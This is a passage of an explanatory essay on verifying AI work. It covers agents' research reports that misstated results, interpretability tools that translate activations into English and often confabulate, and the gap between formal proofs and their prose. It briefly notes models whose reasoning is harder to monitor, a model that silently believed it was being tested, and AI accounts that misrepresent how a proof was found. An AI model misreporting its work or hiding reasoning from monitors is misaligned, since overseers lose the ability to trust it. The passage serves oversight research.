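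Epoch's researchers found these problems by examining the transcripts and checking each result, rather than by judging how the reports read. The agents' reasoning revealed more than their final reports did, just as Young found that models acknowledge hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers. The study covers one research task and a handful of reports, and nobody tested how many readers the reports would have misled. It does show a practical drawback, because a manager who has to check every result saves less time by delegating the work.

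### Text translations of a model's internal activity

Researchers who distrust a model's own account can look inside the model. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into fully explaining how neural networks work and more into tools that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

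One such tool translates internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. A verbaliser receives an activation, the long list of numbers that represents a model's state at one point in a text, and describes it in words. A reconstructor receives only the words and tries to recover the numbers. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *ĥ(z)* the reconstruction, the verbaliser's reward is:

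Reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ(z)*‖²

The reward is highest when the reconstruction matches the original exactly. It does not depend on human approval, so it does not encourage explanations that please a reader, but it does not directly reward truthful ones either.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can do that, just as "the morning star" reliably picks out Venus although Venus is a planet. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

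*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the two properties separately in four translation tools released by Anthropic. One language model read only the description and chose which of ten passages came next in the original text. Another compared each claim in the description with the text the explained model had been reading.

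| Model whose activity the tool describes | Right continuation chosen | Claims that the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Guessing would pick the right continuation 10% of the time, so the descriptions contained a lot of information. They also contained many invented details. One text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three different names, all wrong. Invented names may still help the reconstructor, since they indicate what kind of passage it was. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions got better. They then developed a different reward that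 slowed the increase, but it is also based on information about the activation and not on whether the claims are true.

Lek and colleagues compared the claims with the text, not with the model's computation, so the figures in the last column are not rates of unfaithfulness. A model may represent something the text never mentions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions indicating that Claude believed it was being tested but had not said so. A comparison with the text would probably count such a claim as unsupported even if it were true, although such claims are the most valuable the tool could provide.

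The auditors therefore looked for supporting evidence elsewhere, for example by varying the prompt and using other interpretability methods. It is sensible to treat the translations this way, as leads to be tested. Some monitors on Anthropic's deployed models already rely on tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey's update, the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could fill gaps in a description with what it learned in training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates whether such descriptions represent the target model's knowledge at all, and Lek and colleagues cite evidence that they can reflect the verbaliser's knowledge instead.

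### Prose about computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strongest check on results. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker works correctly and accepts an AI's proof, the formal theorem follows from its assumptions no matter how the AI produced the proof, so readers don't need to trust the AI.

The check does not cover the English text that accompanies the proof. Take the simple theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²:

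1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*²

Suppose the formal proof works by induction, showing that the formula holds for *n* = 1 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The accompanying text might instead describe pairing the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Pairing also proves the theorem, so the text contains no mathematical error, but it describes a different proof. A mathematician who relied on the text to adapt the formal proof to a harder problem would start from the wrong idea.

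The text can also misstate the result. Suppose it describes a theorem about all whole numbers, but a typing error in the formal statement restricts it to numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the formal statement is trivially true and the checker will accept a proof of it. Someone has to read the formal statement and its definitions and confirm that they match the text, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

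Readers here have an advantage over the bank's applicant because they can compare the text with the formal proof. That comparison does not show how the AI found the proof. The AI might have tried thousands of approaches and then presented the one that worked as if it had been the obvious choice. That would be an unfaithful account of the search, but it would not affect whether the theorem is true.

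A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding why the theorem holds. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. They also worried about talks in which authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

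Every submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. AI may help to prepare the slides, but a human author must appear and present. The paper must still contain every proof. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

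The video is a check on whether a person understands the argument, which no proof checker can test. Asking for an explanation is a reasonable way to find out, since Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered gaps in their understanding when they had to explain how a zipper works. But reviewers judge the talk partly by how convincing it is, and a human speaker can also give a plausible explanation without understanding the argument. An author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and reviewers watching a recording cannot interrupt to ask questions.
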